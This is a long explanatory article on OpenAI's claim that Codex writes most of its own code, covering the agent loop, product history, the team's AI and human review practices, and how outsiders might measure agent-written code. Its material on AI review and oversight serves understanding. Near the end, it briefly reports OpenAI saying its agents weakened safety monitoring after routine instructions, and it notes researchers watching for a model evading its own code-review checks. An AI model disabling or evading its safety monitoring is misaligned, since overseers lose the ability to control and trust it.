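# OpenAI's claim that Codex is mostly built by Codex

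## What OpenAI said, and what Codex is

OpenAI makes a coding agent called Codex. A coding agent is a system in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task. Programmers describe the task, such as a bug fix or a new feature, in ordinary English. Codex is itself software, so OpenAI's engineers can also use it to work on its own code. On 9 December 2025, Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, told the technology site Ars Technica, "I think the vast majority of Codex is built by Codex," and added that it was "almost entirely just being used to improve itself".

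Benj Edwards published the interview on 12 December 2025, in *OpenAI built an AI coding agent*. A line under the headline credits the claim to OpenAI and omits "I think", which makes it sound firmer than it was. Embiricos was giving an impression, and he offered no figure and did not define what he was counting. He is well placed to know, but he also has a product to promote. The Codex team has since estimated Codex's share of the code at more than 90 percent.

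### The parts of Codex

The meaning of the claim depends on what "Codex" refers to, and OpenAI uses the name loosely. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of how the tool works, Bolin (2026) applies the name to a command-line tool, a cloud service and a code editor extension, all of which combine a model with a harness.

The model is the neural network that determines what the agent does next. OpenAI produces it by training rather than by writing it line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the network behaves as intended.

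The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the commands the model generates, and returns the results. A person or an agent has to write this part line by line. The command-line tool's code is in a public repository, where outsiders can read it along with the history of every change.

Users can reach the agent through a terminal (a window for text commands), a code editor, the web or a desktop app. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a newsletter article based on OpenAI's engineering posts, describes how one shared core serves them all. OpenAI's team first tried to connect the core to an editor through an existing standard for linking models to tools. That standard poorly supported features a coding agent needs, such as pausing halfway through a task to get the user's approval, so the team wrote its own protocol. The editor extension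 and the desktop app now start a copy of the core on the user's machine. The web version runs it on a server, where the work continues after the user closes the browser tab.

The newsletter ByteByteGo judges that most of the engineering is in this surrounding system, the harness, rather than in the model. Although this isn't a measurement, it is a reason to take a claim about the harness seriously. An agent that writes most of its own harness is writing a large and difficult piece of software, even if it does no work on the model.

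### One task, from request to pull request

Bolin follows a small request through the loop: add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a project to its readers.

The harness places the user's request at the end of a much longer text, the prompt. The prompt begins with standing instructions for the particular model and a list of the tools it may call, including a command shell, a planning tool and web search. The harness then adds a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions for agents that the project's owners have left in a file named AGENTS.md, and the name of the folder where the work takes place. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers, which convert the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model works on. The model generates new tokens in reply.

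The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. In the README example, the model returns some reasoning and a tool call to run "cat README.md", a command that prints the file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. The model can then request the edit, or another command to look at more of the project. The loop continues until the model returns a message with no tool call, in this case one reporting that it has added the diagram. If the user then objects that the diagram lacks something, the harness adds the objection to the full history and the loop starts again.

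One request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each call resends everything that came before it. OpenAI limits the repeated computation by adding new material only at the end of the prompt wherever it can, so that its servers can reuse the work already done on the earlier part. This reuse is easy to break. When the Codex team first let users plug in outside tools, a bug made the harness list those tools in an inconsistent order, so the start of the prompt kept changing and the servers had to redo the work. The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

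On the user's own machine, the task ends with a set of changed files. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes further steps in the cloud version, where a task usually took 1 to 30 minutes at launch. The agent works in an isolated copy of the repository, where it can run the project's tests and, if they fail, revise the code and run them again. It then commits the changes, recording them in the history of its copy, and attaches terminal logs and test results as evidence. The user reads these and can ask for revisions or open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review and then merge or reject.

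In such a task, the agent may write the entire change, but a person chooses the task and decides what to do with the result. Embiricos's sentence is hard to interpret mostly because of this division of labour.

### From the 2021 model to December 2026

OpenAI used the name Codex for a different system before it built today's agent. Vaughan (2026), in *What Is Codex CLI?*, traces the name to a July 2021 paper in which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT language models further trained on public code from the hosting site GitHub. That earlier Codex powered the original GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025). It turned English into code but had no harness to run commands and check the outcome.

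OpenAI released the command-line tool in April 2025, under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify the code. In *openai/codex*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the opening of the tool's prompt, which includes an instruction to the model not to confuse the new tool with "the old Codex language model".

The cloud agent followed on 16 May 2025. It ran on codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Around the start of September, OpenAI combined the terminal, editor and cloud versions into one product under a single ChatGPT account. On 15 September it added GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for coding work. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that in testing this model worked alone on large tasks for more than seven hours at a time.

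This was roughly the product Embiricos was talking about in December 2025. Much of what is now called Codex came later. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* dates the desktop app for Mac to February 2026. On 5 February OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex and said the model had helped create itself. On 9 July the company merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app with three modes, Chat, Work and Codex. By then more than 5 million people used Codex every week, over a million of them for work outside software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

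OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, along with changes to the harness. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model can keep notes and search the earlier conversation when its context window fills up, whereas previously the harness repeatedly summarized the conversation. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI released the newest models in Codex on 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use.

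As of December 2026, Codex is a mode of the ChatGPT desktop app as well as a tool for programmers in the terminal, the editor and the cloud. People may also use its harness without opening Codex itself. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said on a podcast that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, essentially runs the full Codex harness on a cloud machine, as 龙 reports in *Codex主管Tibo*. Embiricos's statement is a year old and doesn't cover the desktop app or any model released since.

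### What "built by" can mean

Suppose an engineer on the Codex team decides that the agent should ask before it deletes a file. She discusses the idea with a colleague, decides how the question should look and writes a three-sentence request. Codex produces 400 lines of code and a set of tests. She reads them, asks for two corrections and merges the result. Should this feature count as built by Codex?

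On one reading, Embiricos meant that the agent produced most of the text in the harness and the apps. This is a claim about the share of code, meaning the fraction of a project's code whose text an AI produced, regardless of who requested or checked it. It is the most modest reading and the easiest to test, at least in principle, because repositories keep a history. But "the vast majority of Codex" could refer to all the code that exists or to the code the team was adding in late 2025. An agent that took over recently would have produced a much larger share of the newer code.

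A stronger claim would be that Codex did most of the work. In the example, the engineer spent a morning noticing the need, choosing the behaviour and judging the result, while the agent wrote 400 lines in a few minutes. It isn't obvious how to weigh one against the other. The agent's share might be large if measured by hours of human effort saved, but small if measured by decisions made. A team could truthfully report that an agent types 95 percent of its code while its members remain as busy as ever, writing requests and reviewing the results.

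The strongest reading is that Codex made the model, the part that makes the decisions. People who hear "Codex builds Codex" and picture an AI designing its own successor have this reading in mind. The example gives no evidence either way, because merging a feature into the harness doesn't change the model. A new model requires a training run, with its data, computing power and the research behind both.

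The interview supports the claim about typing. Embiricos told Edwards that his team uses the same public repository that outside developers can download, which suggests that by "Codex" he meant the software in that repository. He also said that the team had Codex read user feedback and decide what to do about it, and that staff could assign it tickets as they would a colleague. These uses go beyond typing, but they don't make up most of the work of building a product.

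He was more tentative about the model. He said that Codex was writing much of the software for its own training runs and that the team was experimenting with having it monitor those runs.

Two months later, OpenAI went further. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls that model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself", though the examples it gives are narrower. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. Engineers used it to adapt the harness to the new model and to find out why the servers could so rarely reuse earlier computation, the same kind of problem that the tool-ordering bug had caused. The announcement also credits research projects "spanning months or years across all of OpenAI". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called it an overstatement to say, as headlines did, that Codex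 had built itself, and pointed out that some other software companies already used AI for similar jobs, such as managing deployments and handling test results. That assessment seems right, and there is even less reason to read self-creation into what Embiricos said in December than into this announcement, where OpenAI did claim that the model had a role in its own making.

### Who directs and who checks

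When Edwards asked what would be left for people to do, Embiricos distinguished "vibe coding" from "vibe engineering". In vibe coding, a person describes what they want and accepts the AI's code without reading it closely. Vibe engineering is Willison's term for working with an agent while staying responsible for the result. Embiricos said an engineer might ask Codex for a plan, argue over it for a few rounds, let the agent write the code and then review the code carefully. He said this was much more common than vibe coding in OpenAI's own code, though he thought vibe coding suited prototypes and throwaway tools.

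The same person said this in the same interview as the famous sentence, and it limits what that sentence can mean. If engineers negotiate the plan and read the code before merging it, then Codex is not doing most of the building when building includes deciding and checking. Ed Bayes, a designer on the team, similarly compared bringing Codex into a team to taking on a junior developer, who gets accounts on the company's systems and receives assignments.

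OpenAI gave the same account elsewhere. Six days before the interview, it held a public event on vibe engineering with Codex. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the event that the agent helps engineers plan, build and debug while people stay "firmly in charge of the results". Its earlier advice to customers was stricter. At the launch in May 2025, OpenAI said it was essential for users to review and validate all agent-generated code by hand. In September, when it promoted Codex as a reviewer of other people's code, OpenAI recommended using it in addition to human review, not as a replacement.

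None of this proves that the engineers read every line carefully. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has reason to describe its own use of it as responsible, and "carefully reviewing" can mean anything from studying the code for an hour to glancing at whether the tests passed.

### "Almost entirely just being used to improve itself"

Taken literally, the second half of Embiricos's sentence means that nearly everything people do with Codex is work on Codex, which was plainly false in December 2025. Cisco and three other companies had been trying the agent on their own software since before its launch in May. By September, Codex came with every paid ChatGPT plan. In the same interview, Embiricos said that use by outside developers had grown twentyfold since August.

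In February 2026, the media company Every, introducing a podcast with the head of Codex, said that Codex had over a million weekly users, five times as many as in January. That implies roughly 200,000 weekly users in January, only weeks after the interview. The people who build Codex could only have been a small fraction of them. The literal reading has become less true since then. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20 percent of users were knowledge workers, who mostly use it to make things like reports and spreadsheets.

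Even inside OpenAI, building Codex would not have been the main use of Codex. Nearly every engineer there used it by then, according to OpenAI, and most were working on other things, such as the Android app for the video generator Sora.

A better reading is that Embiricos was describing only his own team's use of Codex. He said that Codex builds most of Codex, "so" it is almost entirely being used to improve itself. The second half follows from the first only if he was still talking about his team. Their job is to improve Codex, and they do nearly all their work through it, so their main use of the tool is to improve it. He did not say this explicitly, but it is hard to find another reading in which the sentence makes sense.

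That reading also makes the remark less exotic. Sottiaux later said much the same when explaining why the team had made the code public, that if you are building a coding agent, of course you point it at itself. In both remarks, "itself" mainly means the harness and the apps. When Codex fixes a bug in its own harness, people who use the updated tool get a slightly better one, including the engineer who asked for the fix. The model inside stays the same, and the next improvement comes only when somebody on the team asks for it or has set Codex up to look for it.

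## How the Codex team says it writes and checks Codex

Two months after Embiricos's remark, members of the Codex team described their working habits in much more detail. The fullest account is *How Codex is built* (2026), an issue of Gergely Orosz's newsletter for software engineers, The Pragmatic Engineer. Orosz interviewed Sottiaux, the head of Codex; Shao-Qian Mah, a researcher who trains its models; and Emma Tang, the head of data infrastructure, whose team uses Codex heavily but doesn't build it.

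### The estimate of more than 90 percent

Orosz reports that Codex generated more than 90 percent of "the Codex app's code". He attributes the estimate to the team as a whole and gives no method. The team could have counted lines of code or merged pull requests, or its members could have estimated the share from how often they still type code by hand. The figure looks more like a shared impression than a count, because it is a round number preceded by "more than".

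It is also unclear how much of Codex the estimate covers. OpenAI had released the desktop app earlier that month, and "the Codex app" most naturally means that program, whereas Embiricos had apparently meant the public repository, which includes the core agent and command-line tool. If Orosz meant only the desktop app, the estimate describes an easier case, because such a new program probably contains little code from before the agents were good.

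Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the desktop app, gave a higher number for himself. In Every's *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, the transcript of a February 2026 podcast, he said, "99 percent of the code that I write is using the Codex app." Sottiaux answered, "Same." Ambrosino had started building the app with the command-line tool and the editor extension, and he aimed to move the work into the app itself as soon as he could. These remarks support the team's estimate only loosely, because both men were describing their own current habits and it is unclear how much a person shaped the code they wrote "using" the app.

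The share of code written by Codex also doesn't reflect some of the improvements to Codex. The software company LinearB introduced its January 2026 interview with Sottiaux by saying that the team was "ruthlessly removing the harness". In an example Sottiaux gave Every, users had complained that Codex lost too much information when it shortened a long conversation. The team fixed this by training the model to do the shortening well, which left the harness with a simpler job. A count of lines of code would barely reflect that improvement.

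If the estimate does cover the core agent, it is more surprising there because of the language the team chose. According to 龙's account of a later Sottiaux interview, the team wrote the core in Rust when models were far worse at Rust than at Python or TypeScript. The team wanted a fast, secure program with few outside packages, so that its engineers could read through the ones it used. Sottiaux told Orosz that the team had expected the models to catch up.

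Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code, its competing agent, and used TypeScript, which its model already wrote well. The two companies still reported similar shares, according to Orosz. Citing Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, he wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's estimate was "roughly in line with what Anthropic has reported for Claude Code". Orosz doesn't quote Cherny or date their conversation, so the comparison doesn't establish that the companies were counting the same thing. The agreement is also weak confirmation, because both numbers came from the people who built the products, and neither company would want to report a lower share than its rival.

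The parallel makes the OpenAI claim less peculiar. In tosh's *How Codex Is Built* (2026), a Hacker News forum discussion of the newsletter, one reader objected to talk of Codex improving itself and correctly pointed out that engineers could use Claude, or any other language model, to write code for Codex. Writing the harness takes a good coding agent, and the Codex team uses its own.

### Writing a change

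On the Codex team, the engineer who wants Codex to ask before it deletes a file would give the job to one agent while several others were already busy. Sottiaux told Orosz that a typical engineer on the team runs between four and eight agents in parallel. One agent may be reviewing code while others build a feature, audit security or summarize part of the code. Orosz describes these engineers as "agent managers" who no longer just write code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes another OpenAI team that built an internal product with no hand-written code, but the Codex engineers still write some by hand. Many of the Codex engineers' agents are reading or checking, so eight agents don't produce eight times as much new code.

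An agent starts each new conversation without the habits a colleague would have picked up, so the engineers write those habits down. They put some in the project's AGENTS.md file and others in skills, which are sets of instructions for recurring jobs. By February the team had built more than 100 skills to share internally. With one of them, the agent commits a finished change and opens a draft pull request with a title and description.

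Outsiders can read some of these files in the public Codex repository. OpenAI's *code-review-testing* (2026) requires an integration test for any feature that changes the agent's logic. An integration test starts a test copy of Codex and checks how its parts behave together, whereas a unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation. The file also calls for a list of the main changes in logic and the behaviour users will notice. In the example, the agent would have to add a test in which a copy of Codex tries to delete a file and must stop to ask. If another agent later breaks the feature, the test fails, even if that agent's prompt doesn't explain why Codex should ask.

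Ambrosino said the team had taught the desktop app to run itself fairly well. The agent opens a copy of the app, clicks around, takes screenshots and uploads them to the pull request as evidence. He would like every bug fix to come with a record of the fault, followed by the same clicks working properly, and he thought this might eventually make reading the code less important. Sottiaux put more weight on reading it. "You cannot delegate understanding," he said, though he hoped faster models would help engineers follow each other's code.

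The changes also have to be small enough for someone to understand. The technical lead for Codex told the newsletter Engineering Leadership that he often reminds the agent that a human must review its code. Sometimes he specifies how to divide the work into pull requests, and sometimes he asks Codex how to divide it. He has also written a skill for merge conflicts, which occur when two changes alter the same part of a file in incompatible ways. These conflicts are probably common on a team where everyone runs several agents at once. He considers Codex more disciplined about resolving them than he is.

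### Who has to approve it

When an engineer marks a pull request as ready, Codex automatically reviews it in a separate conversation before any person looks at it. The reviewing agent therefore doesn't inherit everything the writing agent assumed. Dominik Kundel of OpenAI described this step in a talk that Mestci (2026) reported for the cloud company Render in *Four minutes after midnight, Codex said the page was live*.

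In Orosz's account, an engineer can merge a change to non-critical code after the AI review alone, but a change to the core agent also needs a human review. This makes sense because every version of Codex shares the core, so a fault there would reach all of them. Presumably, a new button colour would need only the AI review, and a change that makes Codex ask before deleting files would need both.

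OpenAI had put things differently in December, when *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), the company's summary of its event on vibe engineering, described keeping humans "fully accountable for every line that ships". This is compatible with the February rules only because being accountable for a line doesn't require having read it. Sottiaux told Every that there were normally two rounds of human review, in which engineers read what their own agents present to them and later read what their colleagues submit. Merging after the AI review alone removes the second round but, at least in principle, keeps the first.

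The team releases a new version of Codex internally up to three or four times a day, and publicly every few days. After a merge, the engineer and the rest of her team could be using her feature by the afternoon. This is a good way to find faults that got past the review, but it means they are working with a tool that nobody has had much time to examine.

### What the review model finds

Because people check some code less closely, much depends on the AI reviewer. OpenAI published its most detailed evidence about this reviewer on 1 December 2025, eight days before the interview with Embiricos. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain how they trained the Codex models to review code and what happened when OpenAI's engineers used the reviewer. Sottiaux is one of the six named writers.

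A reviewer that flags everything suspicious will find more of the real faults, but it will also bury them in false alarms, and engineers will stop reading. Two standard measures describe the choice. Recall is the fraction of the real faults that the reviewer finds, and precision is the fraction of its comments that are right. Trębacz and colleagues gave precision priority and accepted somewhat lower recall, because people bypass a tool that wastes their time. They wanted the reviewer to make only those comments whose benefit exceeds their cost, which they calculate as

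P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose an engineer takes 5 minutes to check a comment and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. A comment that is 90 percent likely to be right, about a fault that would take an hour to repair later, is worth 54 − 5 − 1 = 48 minutes. An equally reliable comment about a typo that would waste one minute of somebody's time is worth 0.9 − 5 − 1, or about minus 5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The reviewer should also leave out a suspicion that has only a 10 percent chance of being right, even if the fault would take an hour to repair, because 6 − 5 − 9 is minus 8. One in ten of those suspicions would be correct, so a reviewer that follows the formula perfectly will still withhold some real faults.

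Most earlier attempts at AI code review gave the model only the diff, the lines that a change adds or removes, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. With this limited view, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let it search the whole repository and run the code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again. In a comparison on recent changes to popular open-source projects, human judges found the trained model's comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

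Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. Sottiaux told Orosz in February that around nine in ten comments pointed out a valid issue, which he said was as good as human reviewers or slightly better. Both figures could be true, since the model may have improved in the two months between them, and an engineer can agree with a comment but decide that the fault isn't worth fixing. The lower figure is more informative because it is based on what people did.

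Neither number counts the faults that the reviewer missed, which matter most when an engineer merges code without a human reviewer. The team then depends on recall, which it had partly traded away. Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance "a serious risk" and warned that teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They also reported that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes afterwards, which is encouraging, but they gave no figure.

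When Codex reviews code that Codex wrote, the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may miss the same problems. Trębacz and colleagues were also watching for signs that the model had learned to evade its own checks. They couldn't measure this directly, so as a proxy they looked at pull requests generated entirely by the cloud version of Codex. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of these. Authors changed the code after 46 percent of the comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-generated pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was still "similarly effective".

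Another of their tests fits that conclusion less well. They collected faults in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation the new reviewer could use to find them. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious faults. This is encouraging for AI review in general, because it means checking can take less computation than writing. But the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known faults in Codex's code than in human code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster as it was given less computation. The test also couldn't count faults that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed.

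The "human" code in these comparisons probably includes a good deal of Codex's work. If all three response rates cover the same comments, the overall rate of 52.7 percent means that fully Codex-generated pull requests received at most about an eighth of them. Yet nearly every OpenAI engineer was using Codex by then, and many of them must have been running it on their own machines and submitting the results under their own names. The true difference between AI-written and human-written code could therefore be larger than the measured one.

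### Scheduled runs and too much to read

Some changes to Codex come from scheduled runs rather than an engineer's request. Orosz describes nightly runs in which Codex examines the team's code and proposes fixes. Sottiaux told Every about a task that runs several times a day, picks a file at random, and looks for a subtle bug to fix. It mostly finds bugs in code that users rarely reach, and he said they are trivial to fix and merge. One was in constrained sampling, the mechanism that forces a model's output to follow a required format. He doubted he would ever have found such bugs himself.

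Ambrosino said it felt as if he had 60 of these scheduled tasks running at all times, though some were only tests. One goes through his open pull requests every hour or two, resolving merge conflicts and repairing failed builds to keep them ready to merge. Another, popular with some of his colleagues, reviews what an engineer merged the day before, checks the running product's monitoring systems, and tries to release a fix before anyone notices a bug. Engineers also consult Codex during meetings about Codex. Orosz wrote that since January Codex had been debugging itself, "or at least systems that power it".

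These runs are the closest the staff accounts come to describing a tool that improves itself unprompted, though they mostly make repairs. Codex also does work that people tended to neglect. In September, Sottiaux gave the example of upgrading third-party packages, which matters for security but which engineers put off because it is dull. A model can go through the entire codebase in a few hours. Such work raises Codex's share of the code without replacing work that engineers would otherwise have done.

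Codex also adds to the code people have to read. Sottiaux told Every that checking had become the bottleneck, and that "we have people on the team complaining there's too much code to review". Ambrosino said he was one of those complaining. Sottiaux had seen models rebuild about 95 percent of the desktop app's features from a plan based on screenshots, but somebody then had to click through the copy to check that the buttons worked.

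### Compulsory checks in September 2026

By September 2026 Sottiaux ran a larger OpenAI organization that included Codex. He appeared on The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast on 9 September, and 龙 published a Chinese account with a transcript. Sottiaux said that every pull request at OpenAI now had to pass an AI security check. If the check flags a problem, the system blocks the merge automatically. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026), an English summary of a report by the technology site The New Stack, also describes blocking without human intervention.

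An automatic veto is less radical than it sounds. If it blocks a change by mistake, an engineer loses some time and may have to argue the case. That is less serious than mistakenly approving a change that puts a fault into the product, a risk the team had been accepting for non-critical code since at least February. The veto doesn't imply that OpenAI has stopped requiring people to review the core agent.

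Sottiaux also called the review models superhuman at checking both security and correctness. He said they could trace a change through several layers of dependencies and find logic errors that would take a human reviewer hours to locate. This is plausible, but it mainly describes how fast the models work and how far they can trace a change. A model could outperform every OpenAI engineer in these respects and still miss faults, particularly if its designers had trained it not to report uncertain findings.

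Sottiaux's view of what people should do had moved far from the careful code reading that Embiricos described in December. He expects AI to take over the review of correctness and security. He thinks code review was always partly a way for colleagues to discuss what they were trying to do and whether it was worth doing, and that ideally they would discuss this before anyone writes code. He compares a software component to a box, and thinks engineers needn't care much about what happens inside once they agree on what it must do and which conditions must always hold. If his team works this way, its members could truthfully say that Codex wrote nearly all the code and that they had read much less of it than a year earlier.

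He also said that OpenAI sometimes has 100 agents contributing code to one project over a weekend, a scale of collaboration that used to take years to build up. At February's rate of four to eight agents per engineer, 13 to 25 engineers would normally run that many. Agents can produce a lot of code that conflicts, duplicates itself or fails review, so the number of agents doesn't show how much code OpenAI kept.

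The more a company relies on automatic checks, the more important it is that its agents don't interfere with them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring after receiving routine instructions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

### How far to trust the staff

These speakers know the work at first hand, so their accounts of how the team works are hard to doubt. Sottiaux is unlikely to be mistaken about whether a security check blocks merges or whether his engineers keep several agents running. His estimates are less reliable. Figures like "more than 90 percent" and "nine in ten" could be too high without anyone lying, because they are guesses from memory by people who are proud of the product and whose company sells it.

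The team's complaints deserve more weight than its praise, because OpenAI gains nothing by telling customers that its engineers have too much code to review, or that its reviewer finds fewer of the known faults in Codex's code. Together, these admissions describe a team whose agents write code faster than its people can comfortably check it, as one would expect if the agents do write most of the code.

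Some readers were unimpressed. One commenter in the discussion that tosh started called the newsletter article a marketing piece and asked how often the team has to undo released changes, how many false alarms the reviewer raises, and how many problems it misses. The commenter also wanted to hear from developers instead of managers. Ambrosino is a developer, and Trębacz and colleagues had already published something on false alarms. The questions about undone releases and missed problems are still worth asking, because the answers would show whether lighter human review is doing harm.

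The Codex team is also unusually well placed to use Codex. Sottiaux told Every that the people at OpenAI who use Codex most are the ones building it and its models, so they can change the tool when it causes them problems. They also have unlimited use of it, whereas customers have usage limits. The commenter who asked about false alarms also wanted to know what the team's usage would cost an ordinary group of developers. Engineers who don't pay for their usage can easily decide to have Codex search random files for bugs several times a day. A company that pays for every run might let Codex write just as much of each feature, but it would have more reason to ask whether the sixtieth scheduled task was worth the money.

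## What repositories and finished projects let outsiders count

OpenAI has not published the method behind the team's estimate of more than 90 percent, so outsiders cannot repeat it. But they can read much of the code because, by Embiricos's account, the team worked in the public repository on GitHub. Each commit there records its date, author, description and the exact lines added and removed. If commits also reliably showed whether a person or an agent wrote those lines, anyone could calculate Codex's share.

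Repositories don't let outsiders count how much of Codex was built by Codex, and as of December 2026 no outsider appears to have published such a count. The closest is *codex* (2026), a profile of the repository by Navigara, a service that scores programmers' output. It lists 1,617 commits for September 2026, against a five-month average of 986, and gives the average engineer a score almost six times as high as in spring 2025. Coding agents would be a good explanation for the rise, but Navigara credits every commit to a person, so its figures can't separate Codex's work from the engineers'. Navigara also calls the spring 2025 score a "pre-AI baseline", although OpenAI had released Codex that April and its developers were presumably already using it.

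The scores for individuals are no easier to interpret. Navigara's *pakrym-oai* (2026) rates one engineer on the project as equivalent to 14.9 engineers before AI over a 90-day period in which that engineer's output had halved.

### How to count Codex's changes

An outsider would have to work from the traces that agents leave, such as those in descriptions of changes and branch names. In August 2025 Bolin upgraded the whole repository to a new version of the Rust language. His description, preserved in *Commit graph*, a copy of the project's history, begins "Codex created this PR from the following prompt". The description of a commit from November 2025 ends with a link to a "Codex Task" on ChatGPT's website. A branch is a separate line of work on which a programmer prepares a change, and the cloud version of Codex usually gives its branches names that start with "codex/".

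On 17 February 2026, according to *Commit Graph*, another copy of the history, OpenAI added a feature that can credit Codex as co-author in a commit's description. Until then, as Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, a commit made with the command-line tool looked exactly like a person's. Many still do, because the credit appears only if the user has enabled a particular feature, and users can change the name or leave it out (OpenAI, *Sample Configuration*).

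An outsider could easily calculate the share by adding up the lines in all changes with at least one of these traces that the team merged in some three-month period, then dividing by the total lines in all changes merged in that period. Almost all the changes would come from OpenAI's staff and their agents, because the project's pull-request template restricts outside code contributions to people OpenAI has invited.

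The result would probably be too low, since an engineer can easily use Codex without leaving a trace. Some errors would raise it instead, because people edit what an agent has written. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) quotes a developer on the open-source project Kiln who wrote of one Codex pull request, "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". A count based on branch names would credit that whole pull request to Codex. To measure these errors, somebody would have to pick changes at random and ask the engineers who submitted them how much Codex wrote. OpenAI could get a more accurate measure by matching commits against its logs of Codex sessions.

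Software might identify some of the unmarked work. AgenTag, which Ghaleb published in August 2026, predicts which of five agents wrote a pull request. Vaughan (2026) reports that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 out of 1. But telling agents apart is a different problem from telling an agent from a person. AgenTag also relies more on a pull request's text than on its code, and the Codex team has a skill that writes the text, so a change that an engineer typed by hand could have a description in Codex's style.

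### Work that leaves no trace

A search that relies on one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories using several methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, as most such studies do, would have found 28,154 of them, about 3 percent.

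The search found just 843 Codex commits, in 102 projects. Vaughan (2026) notes in *The Invisible Agent Problem* that another dataset from the same year contains 814,522 Codex pull requests. He attributes the gap to squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can lose their labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Codex commits in the search date from May to October 2025, months before Codex could sign its work. Anyone who searched only commits would have concluded that hardly anybody used Codex.

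Instruction files such as AGENTS.md show that a project expects agents to work on its code, but not how much of it they have written. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) analyses these files from about 6,000 projects, roughly a quarter of the popular and active repositories it surveyed.

OpenAI probably now develops the Codex harness in a private repository and copies finished changes to the public one. The commits that Navigara lists from July 2026 onwards end with the label "GitOrigin-RevId" and a long code, while the ones it lists up to March 2026 do not. Copybara, a Google tool for copying code between repositories, writes a label with that name. Orosz described a divergence between internal and public Codex in August 2026, which is consistent with this explanation. A count based on the newer public history would miss whatever OpenAI keeps private, and the original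 branch names and review comments may not survive the copying. The newer commit descriptions also share the same headings whichever engineer submitted them, so an agent may well be writing them.

Other parts of Codex were never public. The repository's front page describes the command-line agent and only links to the desktop app and the web version. If the team's estimate of more than 90 percent refers to the desktop app, outsiders can't check it. They also can't check the code that OpenAI uses to train its models. Embiricos's claim is a little easier to test, because the public repository was probably the one his team worked in in December 2025, but Codex did not yet sign its commits then.

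### How the choice of lines changes the share

Even someone who knew the author of every line would have to decide which lines to count. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines in a month and an agent writes 9,200 of them. More than half of the new lines are tests or files that a program generated from other files. Three months later, the team has replaced or deleted some of the rest.

| Lines counted | Total | Agent's lines | Agent's share |
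|---|---|---|---|
| All added lines | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% |
| Without tests and generated files | 4,900 | 4,200 | 86% |
| Of those, still there after three months | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |

The team could truthfully report any of these shares. All three would justify "the vast majority", but only the first would justify "more than 90 percent". The difference looks larger in the human share, which rises from 8 percent of everything the team added to 20 percent of the ordinary code that lasted.

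Both adjustments matter. By Navigara's scoring, tests made up 38 percent of the output in the Codex repository in September 2026, more than new features did. As for how long code lasts, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) tracked the code from about 110,000 pull requests by agents and people, and found that later work altered the agents' code more than people's. This doesn't prove that the agents' code was worse, because the agents did most of their work in obscure repositories, where code may change quickly whoever wrote it.

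Bolin's Rust upgrade shows another weakness of counting lines. He warned in the description that the change touched many lines because it rewrote nested "if" statements more compactly. Codex would get a great deal of credit for this tidying if we counted lines.

### Codex's pull requests on GitHub

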